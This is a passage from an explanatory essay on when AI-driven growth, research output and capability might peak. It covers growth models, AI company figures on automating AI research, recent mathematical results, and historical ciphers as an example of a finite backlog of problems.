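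With a floor of 0.5 per cent, the absolute rate would eventually exceed its earlier peak, but only after a very long time. Suppose growth peaks at 10 per cent and then falls evenly to 0.5 per cent over twenty years. Yearly additions to output would be largest when growth was about 7 per cent. By the end of the fall they would be an eighth of that size, and with growth at 0.5 per cent a year, it would take more than four centuries for them to exceed their earlier peak.

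Even without tasks that are permanently closed to machines, growth may depend on people. Between full automation and a permanent human share, Jones and Tonetti place a middle case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Long-run growth in income per person is then

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ the overall strength of the feedback. In the slower version Φ is 0.95, which with population growing by 1 per cent a year gives long-run growth of 19 per cent. If Φ were 0.9, the result would be 9 per cent, and at 1 or above growth would explode. If population stopped growing, as the UN expects this century, the formula would give zero for any Φ below 1. Growth would then have a peak in this case too.

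No one can measure Φ accurately enough to choose between these outcomes. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past, a step they call "heroic". From its answers, they estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

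### Which quantity would peak first?

AI capability, research output, productivity and income per person could all peak at different times. Capability growth would probably peak before research output. A system that has stopped improving can still keep making discoveries, so discoveries can be most frequent after capability has levelled off.

Suppose AI capability follows a logistic curve, doubling every year at first, and that AI at its ceiling solves 5 per cent of the remaining problems each year. The rate of discovery then peaks nearly four years after capability grows fastest. It falls slowly afterwards, halving about every fourteen years. If each discovery takes fifteen years to spread through the economy, the largest yearly gains in productivity come about nineteen years after capability grows fastest. Growth in income per person might peak later still, because firms have to build the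 new machines and the parts of production that improve least can limit the gains.

Productivity growth could also peak earlier, while research was still speeding up. AI that never discovered anything could still raise productivity by doing existing office work more cheaply, and those gains would stop once every office had adopted it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the argument that AI could cause a large but possibly temporary surge in output.

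As with productivity, the date of a peak in capability depends on the measure. If a system fails at 10 tasks in 100 and that number falls by one each year, its average run between failures is 10 tasks at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. Over the same ten years, its success rate rises by one percentage point a year and then stops at 100 per cent.

Ord makes this point about the evaluation group METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress. It rates AI systems by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. The horizon has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster, but METR's longest tasks would take a person only about 16 hours. Even an infinite horizon would mean only that a system is perfectly reliable at tasks like METR's. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples or at inventing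 something new.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind has the most detailed figures of any company. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some parts of the work. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still need human work. It also reports that an internal index based on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. DeepMind attributed its Argon model's unusually high score to more investment and computing power.

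The index therefore rose about 30 per cent faster than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half a year is a short time in which to detect a change of this size, so the acceleration may still be real. With monthly data, doubling the length of the record cuts the uncertainty in a trend to about a third, so another six months of data could be enough to tell.

At the end of November, by contrast, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed faster development and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) summarises his interview with the Financial Times. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect.

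Both statements could be true. DeepMind released several models between the report and the interview, and the effect may have grown. AI could also be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, if progress would otherwise have slowed. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, and Jones suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept that rate from falling rather than raised it.

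Anthropic's figures are more striking, but they measure the pace of research less directly. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, and that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase probably overstates the gain. If writing code used to take 30 per cent of the time on a project, doing it eight times as fast would speed up the whole project by only about 36 per cent.

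Some research projects have sped up far more than that. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem about whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it in a combined 800 hours of work. But people chose the problem, and choosing good problems may be one of the slow tasks that remain.

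### What does a count of solved problems measure?

Mathematics has changed faster than any of these company figures. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported that month. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

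A graph of famous problems solved per year would therefore rise sharply in 2026. But famous open problems are a backlog that mathematicians collected over more than a century and had failed to solve. When a new method can suddenly solve many of them, the count for that year can rise steeply even if the number of new questions that mathematicians find worth asking hasn't changed.

Like Huebner's count of inventions, this one gives every entry equal weight. The Riemann hypothesis, which many other theorems assume, therefore counts no more than a minor puzzle that leads to no other results. A proof's methods can also be worth more than its conclusion, and that value becomes clear only when other people use those methods.

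Mathematics may also be unusually easy for AI to speed up. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in July that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though very unlikely to be found by brute-force search. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists. A new drug still needs years of trials, however quickly AI designs it. A peak in mathematics could therefore come and go long before one in medicine.

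### A list of old ciphers

Unsolved historical ciphers are a small example of a backlog that is running out. AFP reported in October 2026 that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of them, including an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals that an engineer deciphered in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that most of the list had been solved since mid-September.

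If nobody adds to the list, the rate must soon drop, because solving more than half the ciphers in a few weeks leaves too few to sustain that pace for as long again. Suppose there were 100 ciphers and people solved 60 in the first four weeks. If each remaining cipher still had a 60 per cent chance of being solved in any four weeks, the next two periods would bring 24 solutions and then about 10. The real decline would probably be steeper, because people would solve the easier ciphers first and some texts may be too short to have only one plausible reading.

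AI models could double in ability during those twelve weeks, and the number of solutions would still fall because the supply of puzzles was shrinking. Anyone who used that number to measure AI progress would wrongly conclude that progress had peaked in September. Huebner's count of inventions is open to the same doubt in reverse, since a falling rate might mean that inventors were running out of ideas or getting worse at finding them.

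Innovation in general differs from the list of ciphers because solving one problem often creates others. The invention of the transistor made it possible to work on building a microprocessor, whereas deciphering one general's letter rarely produces another encrypted letter. The supply of ciphers isn't quite fixed either, since historians still find new ones in archives. If they found five a year, the number solved each year would eventually settle at five, however good AI became.

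The same limit could apply to innovation once AI has solved the existing problems within its reach. The rate would then depend on how quickly new problems appeared, and each more capable model might bring another burst by solving problems that were too hard for the last one. If AI also became good at finding worthwhile problems, the supply of problems could grow along with the ability to solve them, and the rate might not fall until technology reached a more basic limit.
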